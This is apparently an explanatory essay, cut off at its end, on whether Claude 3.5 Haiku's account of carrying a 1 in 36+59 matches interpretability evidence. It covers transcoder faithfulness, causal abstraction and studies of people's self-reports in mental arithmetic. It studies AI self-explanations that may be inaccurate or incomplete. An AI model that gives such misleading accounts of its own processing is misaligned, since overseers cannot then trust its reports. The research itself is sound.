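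They also found that networks with identical behaviour can differ internally. Thirty small networks learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. But ten of them needed two units to carry that information, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was that some set of attention heads, no larger than a given size, is enough to control the answer. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions.

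One successful example shows that some set of heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Similarly, one good carry variable would show that a model carries, but to show that it doesn't, researchers would have to exclude every place and form in which a carry might exist. Because directions are continuous, there is no finite list of them to check.

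Certification doesn't solve the problem of parasite features, though. With enough swaps, an experimenter could certify the true claim that some direction in Llama changes the tens digit as a carry would. But the same claim would also be true of a carry worth 7. We can use statistics to work out how sure to be that a map passes the test, but not whether passing means that the network uses the variable.

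### Which replies would rescue the carry?

One reply is to restrict the maps in advance, usually to linear ones. One reason is that the parts of a transformer start by taking weighted sums of the activations, so later layers can easily use a variable stored along a direction. A complicated non-linear map can extract things that later layers couldn't. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites growing evidence that models store some information in non-linear forms. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, found a curved representation of numbers. A strict limit on the maps could therefore hide a real carry, but loosening it lets in false ones, and the paper finds no principled way to set it.

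For Llama, no limit that researchers have tried so far on the allowed maps supports the carry account. With rotations, they find no convincing carry, and with slightly more general maps, they find one that the model doesn't seem to use. A better approach may be to run the same search for variables that nobody thinks the model uses, such as a carry worth 7, and to count a success only if the real variable does clearly better. The real carry did not do clearly better in the experiments on Llama.

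Another reply is that a map should work on inputs it was not trained on. This requirement rules out many of the maps from the proof, which depend on knowing every input in advance. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested its non-linear maps on names that weren't in the training examples, the IIA was low. But parasite features can meet this requirement. The imitation carry worked on unseen sums. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map that made Llama's judgement of whether a review was positive depend on whether it was about food or entertainment. On words that weren't used to train the map, a swap made the intended judgement an average of 37 times more likely relative to the other. A real carry should generalise, but testing for generalisation can't distinguish it from this kind of imitation.

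A third possibility is that we should believe the simplest map that fits. The Pythia results give this some support, since simple maps fitted well only after the model had learned the task, while complex ones always fitted. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they ask why one extra neuron should be enough to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity also doesn't obviously favour the school method. The carry algorithm is short, but the map used to find it in a network may not be, and a fair comparison has to count both. The imitation carry in Llama needed only a slightly more complex map than usual, so a preference for simple maps would have excluded it only narrowly.

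The most promising reply is a stricter test of whether the model uses the variable in normal operation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts of the network it leaves out make no difference. For a carry, researchers could remove the variable and see which sums go wrong. If the model depends on it, the model should do worse on 27+64, which needs a carry, but not on 21+34. They could also check whether sums with a carry already lie in the region that produces the larger tens digit. These tests could rescue the carry account, because a carry that the model uses should pass them unless the model has a backup. The only candidate checked this way so far, the one in Llama, failed.

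Finally, we could accept that several descriptions are true at once. Physicists can describe the same moving body with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues mention as theories that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The carry account and the parallel-pathway account make different predictions, so the comparison doesn't apply to them. They could both be true as descriptions at different levels, but only if the parallel pathways produce a carry and then use it.

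Both accounts could be true if a carry and a size estimate each contributed to the tens digit. "I carried the 1" would then be a true but incomplete explanation, and we would still need evidence that a carry contributed to the answer.

A pragmatist could set a lower standard and ask only whether a description is useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if people say what they want the explanation for. For example, the imitation carry in Llama is useful for changing the tens digit of an answer, but not for predicting when Llama's sums will go wrong, because the model doesn't seem to rely on it.

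## How far can the circuit diagram be trusted as the standard?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it computed 36+59 looks wrong because it doesn't match the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues published. But the graph is also an indirect description of the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the graph first explains a replacement model, and explains Haiku only if the replacement is faithful to it. They compare this to biologists studying one organism because it is manageable and then drawing conclusions about another.

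### From the model to the diagram

Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a CLT on recordings of the original model's activity. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the activations going into one MLP and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. The CLT's copy of an MLP's output is the total of what the active features write there:

copy of the output at layer L = sum of (activity × what the feature writes to layer L), over all features that read from layer L or earlier

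Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces the squared difference between its outputs and those of the layers it copies, plus a penalty for active features. Neither term depends on whether the CLT reaches the right output by the same steps as the original model.

Swapping all the MLPs for their copies lets small errors build up from layer to layer. In the 18-layer research model, the version with the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases. This test left out easy cases, in which the original was more than 80% confident.

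Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between each copy and the real output. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, at their values from the original's run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original because they built it to do so, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

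These corrections leave gaps in the graph. An error node influences later features, but the graph doesn't show where its contribution came from. When Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. If Claude's carry were in the part of its activity that the CLT fails to copy, the graph wouldn't show it either.

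The graph also treats attention as frozen, so it does not show why attention moves particular information. Asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had picked that option. For 36+59, the graph can show what information moved from the two numbers to the equals sign, but not why attention moved it.

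The graph also normally includes only active features. Suppose Claude had a feature for "no carry" that lowered the tens digit whenever the ones digits added up to less than 10. It would be inactive on 36+59, so the graph would omit it, even though its inactivity would help explain the answer.

Pruning then typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves only about one in 500 of the connections, which reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. The researchers group the remaining features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough. They don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagram explains, since they deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

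Feature labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" because they had looked only at examples of text, but it represented a 6 plus a 9. They corrected the label by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums, a check that isn't available for most subjects.

### How large are the measured gaps?

The published figures come from different models and measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single error rate for the 36+59 graph.

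| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised error in copying MLP outputs | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| The same error | 11.5% | 18-layer research model |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of one feature on another | 0.72 | Not stated |
| Similarity in direction of the effects of a disturbance, one layer later | About 0.6 to 0.8 | 18-layer research model |
| Prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

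To get the correlation, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. A result of 0.72 means the graphs ranked the effects by size fairly well. It doesn't mean 72% of the arrows were correct.

They also disturbed the activity in both the corrected replacement and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes were in broadly similar directions. The differences compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. This matters for the carry because, in the school method, the ones digits affect the tens digit only through an intermediate step. The replacement is least reliable for chains like this, especially if they run through many layers.

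The last row is an informal estimate by Lindsey and colleagues of how often they learned something from a graph. It doesn't imply that the other three-quarters of the graphs were false, or that the successful quarter were accurate in every detail.

### A shortcut that the original does not take

A smaller copying error would not show that the circuit diagram is correct, because a replacement model can give the right outputs by different steps. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically faithful if its steps match the original's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has less freedom than a sorting algorithm because it has to match the original's output at every layer, but its steps can still differ within a layer.

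In Olah's example, the original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so one neuron handles positive values of x and the other negative values. A transcoder, the single-layer version of a CLT, easily learns the same solution from random lists.

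Olah then made one list, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in about 5% of the training data. The original treats this list like any other and uses three active neurons, one for each 1. The transcoder memorised the list by learning an extra feature that recognises all of it and outputs the whole answer. This reduces the sparsity penalty because only one feature is active instead of three.

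The difference appears when the list changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature's activity is x₁+x₂+x₃−2 and it writes this amount to each of the first three places. On the repeated list its activity is 1, which gives the correct output of (1, 1, 1). If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the extra feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes in response to each input. Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the transcoder during training for any difference between its Jacobian and the original's. Comparing the full tables would take a great deal of computation, so the method compares how the two respond to small random changes in the input. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three separate numbers remained slightly distorted.

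Olah presents the remedy as preliminary and notes two problems with it. A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. And in a real model, where many concepts share the same neurons, some of the Jacobian is probably a by-product of this sharing, so matching it exactly may not be desirable.

For arithmetic, the example suggests that a CLT could contain a memorised entry for a sum that is common in its training text, even if the model calculates that sum. This is more likely for 2+2 than for 36+59.

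### Two steps turned into one

A more serious problem for the carry is a replacement that leaves out an intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The expression is true if exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. With +1 for true and −1 for false, the network's two layers are:

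- Layer 1: e = ReLU(a−b−1), f = ReLU(b−a−1), g = ReLU(c−d−1), h = ReLU(d−c−1)
- Layer 2: output = ReLU(e+f+g+h−1)

e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f is 1 if a is false and b is true. So e+f is 1 exactly when "a XOR b" is true, and g+h is 1 exactly when "c XOR d" is true. The output is 1 only when both sums are 1.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false.

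Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so e and g are both 1 and the output is 1. Intervening to set e to 0 in the original changes the output to 0. The same intervention in the CLT would leave the output at 1, because the CLT copies the right value of e but nothing later uses it.

The paper argues that the sparsity penalty encourages this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes across all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.4, while two features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature also writes to a later layer than when the later layer has its own active feature.

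Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a related risk. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for the two places repeatedly activating each other. The CLT's graph was shorter and easier to read but omitted this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful on this prompt.

The evidence from language models is more indirect. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can write only to their own layer, had similar numbers in every layer. When the researchers traced Gemma-2-2B's answers to several dozen prompts, nearly all the influence in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, it came from layers at all depths.

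The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a standard software licence, where the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The CLT's graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which had no counterpart in the CLT. Suppressing this feature and similar ones changed the completion from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, so the feature wasn't specific to the memorised text.

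Some readers have objected that it may not matter that the CLT uses a single layer, since one layer could compute the toy function perfectly well. That is true if all we want is the answer, but the CLT is supposed to show how the original model gets it. Readers have also objected that the researchers should have compared the CLT and the model on inputs other than true and false, because a faithful replacement should also make correct predictions in new situations. Such a test would be useful, but passing it wouldn't prove that the steps match, because different methods can give the same results, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

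The licence example also has more than one possible interpretation, because no one knows how Gemma completes the text. The CLT might be right, and the per-layer transcoders might have added a step. The penalty explanation is uncertain too. Penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to should reduce the bias, but someone who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

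### What this means for the missing carry

The carry algorithm has an intermediate step like the one the toy CLT left out. A CLT could represent this step with early features for particular combinations of digits, each writing directly to later layers. The graph would then show no carry even if Claude computed one, so a missing carry is only weak evidence that Claude didn't use one.

The CLT did not collapse everything, though. The graph for 36+59 has several stages, and a complete lookup table would need far more entries for 10,000 sums than for 16 logical inputs. Lindsey and colleagues also found an intermediate step when Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the answer, Austin, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. The same graph also contained a shortcut alongside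 this two-step route. The shortcut could be real or a partial collapse like the one in the toy model.

The parallelogram constraint is another reason to believe in the lookup step. Under this constraint, Ameisen and colleagues argue, no feature can get from two separate numbers to their exact sum in one step. The constraint applies to any unit that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, which they say includes the neurons in the original model. Claude's MLPs therefore also need some intermediate step between the digits and the final 5.

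But the constraint doesn't determine what that step is, and it didn't prevent the collapse in the toy model. No single feature can compute XOR either, so the toy CLT used a separate feature for each case. The constraint also gives no reason to expect the carry to be missing, because a carry is easier to compute than the last digit. A neuron can detect a carry with a single threshold, by adding the ones digits and checking whether the total is above 9.5.

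The constraint also does not apply to every kind of neuron. Models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which pass one weighted sum through a gate and multiply the result by another. For whole numbers a and b, if the two sums are a+b−4.5 and 5.5−a−b, the product is positive only when a+b is 5. A neuron like this could detect an exact sum without a lookup step.

A carry could also be present but split across several features. CLT features are often more specific than the concept a researcher has in mind, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger CLTs had more specific features. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general one covers something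 like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

A single carry feature should be easy to recognise in the plots of all 10,000 sums, because it would fill a triangle in every ten-by-ten block, where the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Ameisen and colleagues describe no such feature. But if the carry were split like "during", it might appear as many lookup features, one for a 6 and a 9, another for a 7 and an 8, and so on. Researchers would have to group these and test whether they raise the tens digit while the features for 1+4 and 2+3 do not. The published account describes only the lookup features' effect on the last digit.

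Interventions on the original model provide a partly independent check. Šekrst and Geld note that the features being changed belong to the CLT, but the resulting answer comes from the original model. If the CLT misrepresented the original's computation, its predictions would tend to fail. But some of the other effects in these experiments are nearly guaranteed to match the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppress a feature, they change the MLP outputs over a range of layers and then hold them fixed to avoid counting the same effect twice. The direct influence of one feature on another within that range therefore has to agree with the graph. Only the final answer and indirect effects in later layers can contradict it.

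This weakens one of the results for addition. Suppressing the ones digits left the size pathway mostly intact, which seemed to be evidence against a carry. But if Claude computes its carry within the range of layers that the researchers held fixed, the carry would keep its old value and the tens digit would not change. The researchers also froze attention during these experiments, so they couldn't have detected any influence of the ones digits on attention patterns. The changes in Claude's final answers are more informative, because they don't depend on the accuracy of the graph.

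Studies that didn't use a CLT also found evidence of separate components for size and last digit, though in other models. They include the work on heuristics and helices, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, in groups that track the sum modulo numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. Claude's two pathways are therefore probably not an artifact of the CLT. But this agreement supports only what the graph contains, since a network could have both pathways and also a carry that the graph misses.

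### Tracing circuits with the model's own neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problems of a trained replacement by tracing circuits in a model's own MLP neurons. They challenge the common view that neurons are too hard to interpret for this purpose. On a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the relevant behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. They also repeated the Dallas experiment on that model's instruction-tuned version and found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps such as getting from a city to its state.

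This removes the copying error, because the neurons are parts of the original model. Arora and colleagues still simplify the model by freezing attention when they calculate how much each neuron contributes, but they test the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later half of each model, these "neuron features" made up 14% to 59% of the active features, and about half in most of the Gemma and Qwen models.

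The features that didn't copy neurons matched the original MLP less closely. The Jacobian of one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 against the Jacobian of the MLP it imitated, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that copied neurons scored about the same on their own, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05. By Olah's measure, nearly all of the transcoder's faithfulness came from those that copied neurons.

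Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In one pair, each transcoder had about 262,000 features. About 20,000 features appeared in both, and most of these were neuron features. With a different training method that uses the same kind of threshold as Anthropic's CLT, about 67,000 features appeared in both, and most were not neuron features. So a feature can be reproducible without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the shared features that don't match neurons are.

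Their evidence on CLTs is preliminary but relevant to the missing carry. In two public CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They suggest that these long-range connections do not reflect the original model's computation. Connections of the same kind let the toy CLT skip its intermediate step.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for transcoder features that match the 28 addition neurons in Llama. Switching off those neurons reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder with about 131,000 features, 87 wrote to the same part of the model's activity, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons, and removing only those 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and they regard these features as artefacts of training. But removing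 all 87 reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63 did, which suggests that the 24 may still contribute.

Neurons are better only for some purposes. They often respond to several unrelated things, especially when only weakly active. They are also much worse than transcoders at picking out very specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

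None of these comparisons includes a Claude model. Anthropic could trace 36+59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku's own neurons and look for any that are active when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Such neurons would show that the CLT had missed or split a carry signal, and researchers would then have to test whether the model uses that signal to set the tens digit.

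## How do psychologists check people's accounts of their own mental arithmetic?

Psychologists who study mental arithmetic also compare self-descriptions with indirect evidence, and they can't swap one digit for another inside a person's head to see what changes. They usually give someone many sums and ask right after each one how they solved it. They then check whether the reported methods fit the person's response times, errors or brain activity. If people say they counted, for example, the sums that need more counting should take longer.

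### Sorting sums by what children say

In 1972, Groen and Parkman timed first graders on small sums and found that the smaller of the two numbers best predicted how long they took. Each extra unit in the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds, according to *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013). This suggested that children start from the larger number and count up, solving 3+6 by counting "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy, and for about 15 years they widely accepted that first and second graders always added this way.

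Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes a 1987 study that overturned this view by also asking the children what they had done. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose steadily with the smaller number. But the children reported five methods, and most reported using at least three. They said they had used the min strategy on only 36% of trials. The smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in response times on those trials, but less than 40% on trials where they reported any other method.

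The average was misleading because a mixture of methods can produce a rising trend even if only some of them involve counting up. Researchers used the children's reports to separate the methods, and the times then supported the reports. Children who were inventing their explanations are unlikely to have claimed to count up on just the trials where the times fitted. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* describes a similar check on 106 Dutch children, whose reports were largely consistent with known patterns in multiplication.

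Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, then followed nine children aged 4 and 5 who had shown no sign of knowing the min strategy. The children solved seven problems a day for about 30 sessions, on video, and explained their method after each problem. Seven of the children discovered the strategy. But some said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. These reports were plainly wrong, not just coarser descriptions, because they gave a different starting number from the one heard on the recordings.

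Most mental arithmetic is silent, and larger sums can be solved in more ways. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34+68. So even when a person does a sum, a method's being standard is poor evidence that they used it.

### When asking changes the answer

Adults say they remember the answers to most small sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot describe a 1996 study by LeFevre and colleagues, in which 16 adults solved each of the 100 single-digit additions once. For sums other than ties such as 3+3, they reported remembering the answer to more than 80% of those with totals up to 10, but only 47% of larger ones.

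Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found that the instructions could change which strategies adults reported. The instructions might have affected only what people said, or also how they added. Because of the second possibility, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) collected timings and strategy reports in separate sessions for *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*.

People seem to change methods when conditions change. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7+4=12 were correct. When they had to do a second task or were kept from using inner speech, fewer reported counting and more reported remembering the answer. The lecture presents this as a real change of method. If so, a person's report can be accurate for the sum they just judged but a bad guide to how they add under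 other conditions.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists needed a theory of how people produce verbal reports, just as a physicist who weighs something needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. On this view, a report is behaviour to explain, like a response time. Researchers should keep it as data without assuming that it is a direct observation of thought.

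### Comparing reports with brain activity

In 2011, Grabner and De Smedt added a further measure, electrical activity recorded from the scalp (EEG). In *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, people solved small and large additions and subtractions and said after each one whether they had remembered the answer or worked it out. When they said they had remembered it, the theta rhythm, a slow brain wave, was stronger on the left side of the head. When they said they had worked it out, the faster alpha rhythm dropped more on both sides.

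People usually remember the answers to small problems, so this difference could have come from the size of the problems rather than the method used. Grabner and De Smedt therefore compared only large problems, and the theta rhythm was still stronger when people said they had remembered the answer. Vogel, Brunner and colleagues later found similar patterns in fourth graders.

The reports therefore contain information about brain activity that the size of the problem doesn't provide. But the comparison is between two broad categories, so it can't confirm a particular step, such as carrying a 1, or show that "remembered" always refers to the same process.

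### Do adults count without noticing?

Psychologists disagree about whether adults who say they remembered the answer to a very small sum actually did. Adults take longer to answer when the numbers are larger, even when they say they remembered the answer. Groen and Parkman found that adults' times rose by only 20 ms per unit, which they considered too fast for counting. They suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer and count only when memory fails, on roughly 5% of trials.

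Barrouillet and Thevenot reopened the question by timing 91 adults on the 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4. Except when the two numbers were the same, the adults took steadily longer as either number increased. Barrouillet and Thevenot proposed that practice had turned childhood counting into a very fast scan along the number sequence. To add 3 and 2, the mind would move three steps along the sequence and then two more, ending at 5. But they hadn't asked the participants how they solved the sums, so some might have been counting deliberately.

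Uittenhove and colleagues tested 90 students on all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each. A week later, the students solved each sum once more and reported how they had done it. The researchers then focused on 51 students who said they had remembered the answers to all 12 "very small" sums, which add two different numbers from 1 to 4, and to nearly all other sums with totals up to 10.

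These students' times on the very small sums still rose by about 45 ms for each unit added to either number. They took about 720 ms to answer 2+1 and 918 ms to answer 4+3. The rise was steeper for students with less working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, as the researchers would expect if the process had several steps. On most other sums with totals up to 10, the times didn't rise with the total. Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that the students were counting on the very small sums and mistook this for remembering. They suggest that this kind of counting works only for numbers up to 4 because people can hold only about four items in a single focus of attention.

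Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, defended the students' reports. If the students moved through every unit of both numbers, 1+4 and 2+3 should take equally long, since both need five steps. But the 51 students averaged 795 ms for 1+4 and 843 ms for 2+3. Chen and Campbell also saw no real break at 4. Apart from sums with a 1, the times rise in a nearly straight line from totals of 5 to totals of 8, such as 2+6.

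They also objected to the week between the timings and the reports. Practice makes people more likely to remember an answer, so a student could have worked out 3+4 early in the first session and remembered it by the second. The researchers would then have counted all the student's earlier trials on that sum as remembered. Even a few slow calculations could make the average time rise with the size of the sum, because people calculate more often on larger sums. The researchers had collected the reports separately to avoid influencing the students' methods, but this meant they didn't know which methods the students had used on the timed trials.

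Chen and Campbell also showed that memory could produce the same pattern without any counting. They used a computer model in which similar sums compete during recall, so that 3+5 interferes with 3+4, and the competition is stronger for larger numbers. The model's retrieval times correlated at 0.96 with the students' times on the 12 very small sums, although the model didn't reproduce the extra speed of sums with a 1.

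In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied that the straight line appears only if you leave out totals of 9 and 10, which the students answered faster than the line predicts. They also argued that the memory model predicts rising times for the other small sums, but Uittenhove and colleagues found no rise there. This is a reasonable objection to the model, but it doesn't explain the 48 ms difference between 1+4 and 2+3. In *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, Baroody argues that the evidence for remembering isn't conclusive either.

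The response times therefore can't show that the students were wrong without an agreed theory of how long remembering takes, because remembering might also produce a rise of 45 ms per unit.

### Testing the measures on known cases

Researchers on both sides responded by comparing the disputed sums with tasks where they were more confident of the method people used. Campbell and Chen, in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, started from an alphabet task in which people work out B+4 by counting "C, D, E, F". Practising B+3 made people faster at B+2 and B+1, which use some of the same steps. If adults also count to solve 4+3, practising it should speed up 4+2 and 4+1. Three experiments with 108 people found no such improvement.

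A failure like this means little if the test can't detect a shared procedure or if people are already as fast as they can be. The alphabet task addresses the first problem. Chen and Campbell address the second by pointing out that people get faster at adding 1 when they repeat the same sums, so there was room for improvement. They also report that practice on some sums with 0 speeds up others, as they would expect if people use a general rule for adding 0. This pattern of results is probably the strongest evidence that people remember the answers, though a highly automatic scan might not behave like slow counting through the alphabet.

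A later EEG study, *Fact retrieval or compacted counting in arithmetic* (2022), used multiplication as the known case, because there is broad agreement that adults remember the answers to single-digit multiplications. It reports that the brain activity of 40 adults was more similar than different for very small additions and multiplications, which favours the view that adults remember the answers to those additions too. To test whether the measure could detect a difference in method, the researchers checked that it distinguished problems whose answers people said they had remembered from those they said they had worked out. This check makes the result more convincing, but it depended partly on people's reports.

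Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, used young children as the known case of counting, since at least half of children still count at the age of 8 or 9. They scanned 128 people from that age to adulthood and examined brain regions that were more active for larger sums in the youngest group. In one of these regions, the effect of a sum's size on activity grew stronger with age, but only for numbers up to 4. This supports the theory that people count automatically, which predicts a difference between numbers up to 4 and larger ones. However, activity in a region can depend on the size of a sum even if the region isn't involved in counting.

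However, in the most recent study, *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, Andras and Macizo (2026) tested 61 first and sixth graders and found that sixth graders still took longer to solve larger sums, not counting ties. They consider this inconsistent with the idea that very small sums have a mechanism of their own, and they describe the debate as "heated".

Interpretability researchers could test their tools the same way, by checking whether an attribution graph shows a carry in a network they know performs one.

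### Is "I just remembered" false or only coarse?

Uittenhove and colleagues had described remembering to the students as "you remember the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind". This implies both that the answer comes to mind spontaneously and that it is retrieved from memory. If the students did count, their reports of remembering would be true of what they noticed, because the answer seemed to them to come spontaneously, but false about how the answer arose.

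When the students chose "remembered" over "counting" from the list of methods, they may have meant only that they hadn't counted on purpose, because the example of counting they had been given was deliberately counting up from 7 to solve 7+4. Their reports would then be true even if they had counted without intending to. Uittenhove and colleagues call the reports mistaken because they understand them as claims about the process.

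Ericsson and Simon's conditions help explain why the students might not have known. People can report information reliably only if they paid attention to it at the time. As a process becomes automatic, they pay attention to fewer of its intermediate steps, and when asked about the rest, they have to infer what they did. Asking a general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", also encourages people to piece together a typical method from whatever they can recall, rather than report how they solved one particular problem.

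These two conditions concern the level of detail. The first limits how finely people can describe a process, and the second affects whether they describe one occasion or summarise many. Ericsson and Simon's other conditions are mostly about reliability. A report is better if people give it during the task or soon after, before they forget, and if giving it doesn't require them to look for things they would normally ignore.

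Asking the students right after each sum therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute, because they can only report steps they noticed. If the scan is automatic, they never attended to its steps, and they would say that the answer just came to them whether they had counted or remembered it.

More detail can make a report more credible. Ericsson and Simon give the example of people who say they used subgoals to solve a problem. That claim alone is weak evidence, because people could make it without remembering anything about the solution. Describing specific subgoals that fit the other evidence is stronger, because it is harder to do without remembering the steps. The details in Claude's explanation of 36+59 don't make it more credible, because the model could have produced them from the problem alone.

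## Which mismatches are real errors?

The students who said they had remembered a small sum may have been right about what they noticed and wrong about how the answer arose. Claude's explanation of 36+59 could also be partly right, so we should judge its claims one at a time. Claude said that it added, that 6 and 9 made 15, that it carried a 1, and that it then added the tens. Because the explanation mentions nothing else, it also suggests to the reader that nothing else contributed.

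### Five claims in one sentence

Claude did add 36 and 59. That statement is at Marr's computational level, so any method that reliably gives the sum would make it true. Several of the same features are active when Claude adds in other contexts, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised answer to this one question.

Claude also combined the 6 and the 9, but it may not have got 15. The lookup feature that Lindsey and colleagues found for this pair contains the information that the ones add up to 15, but according to the published account, later features use only the 5. The remaining ten is what a pupil would carry, so this part of the claim depends on whether Claude carried the ten.

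Whether the model used a carry is undecided, but the evidence leans against it. The graph shows no carry, and searches in other models found none that those models clearly use, although the tools could have missed one. Dalton reviewed earlier research on arithmetic in language models and found no known representation that changes a digit of the answer, updates the carry from that digit and preserves the rest of the calculation. Most of that research didn't use sums with carries, so the lack of findings is partly due to a lack of testing.

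The claim that the tens came after the ones is partly right even if the parallel-pathway account is correct. On that account, Claude never adds 3 and 5 separately, but the tens digit of the answer still depends on the last digit. If the estimate is 92, a final 5 gives 95 and a final 8 gives 88, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. In the school method, replacing the 6 with a 9 would also change the last digit to 8, but the tens digit would stay at 9. So the ones affect the tens digit in both methods, but in different ways. "Then added the tens" is probably false as a description of the steps.

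Claude's omissions are harder to judge. It was asked for a brief answer, which is a good reason to leave things out. But the steps it listed are enough to produce 95, so a reader would naturally conclude that they were the whole method. That conclusion is false if Claude used a size estimate, though the explanation is true but incomplete if Claude used both an estimate and a carry.

| Claim | Verdict |
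|---|---|
| Claude added 36 and 59 | True |
| It combined 6 and 9 to get 15 | True for the final 5, undecided for the ten |
| It carried a 1 | Undecided, leaning false |
| It added the tens after the ones | Probably false at the algorithmic level |
| Nothing else contributed | Probably false, if silence counts as a claim |

### Omissions, idealisations and wrong steps

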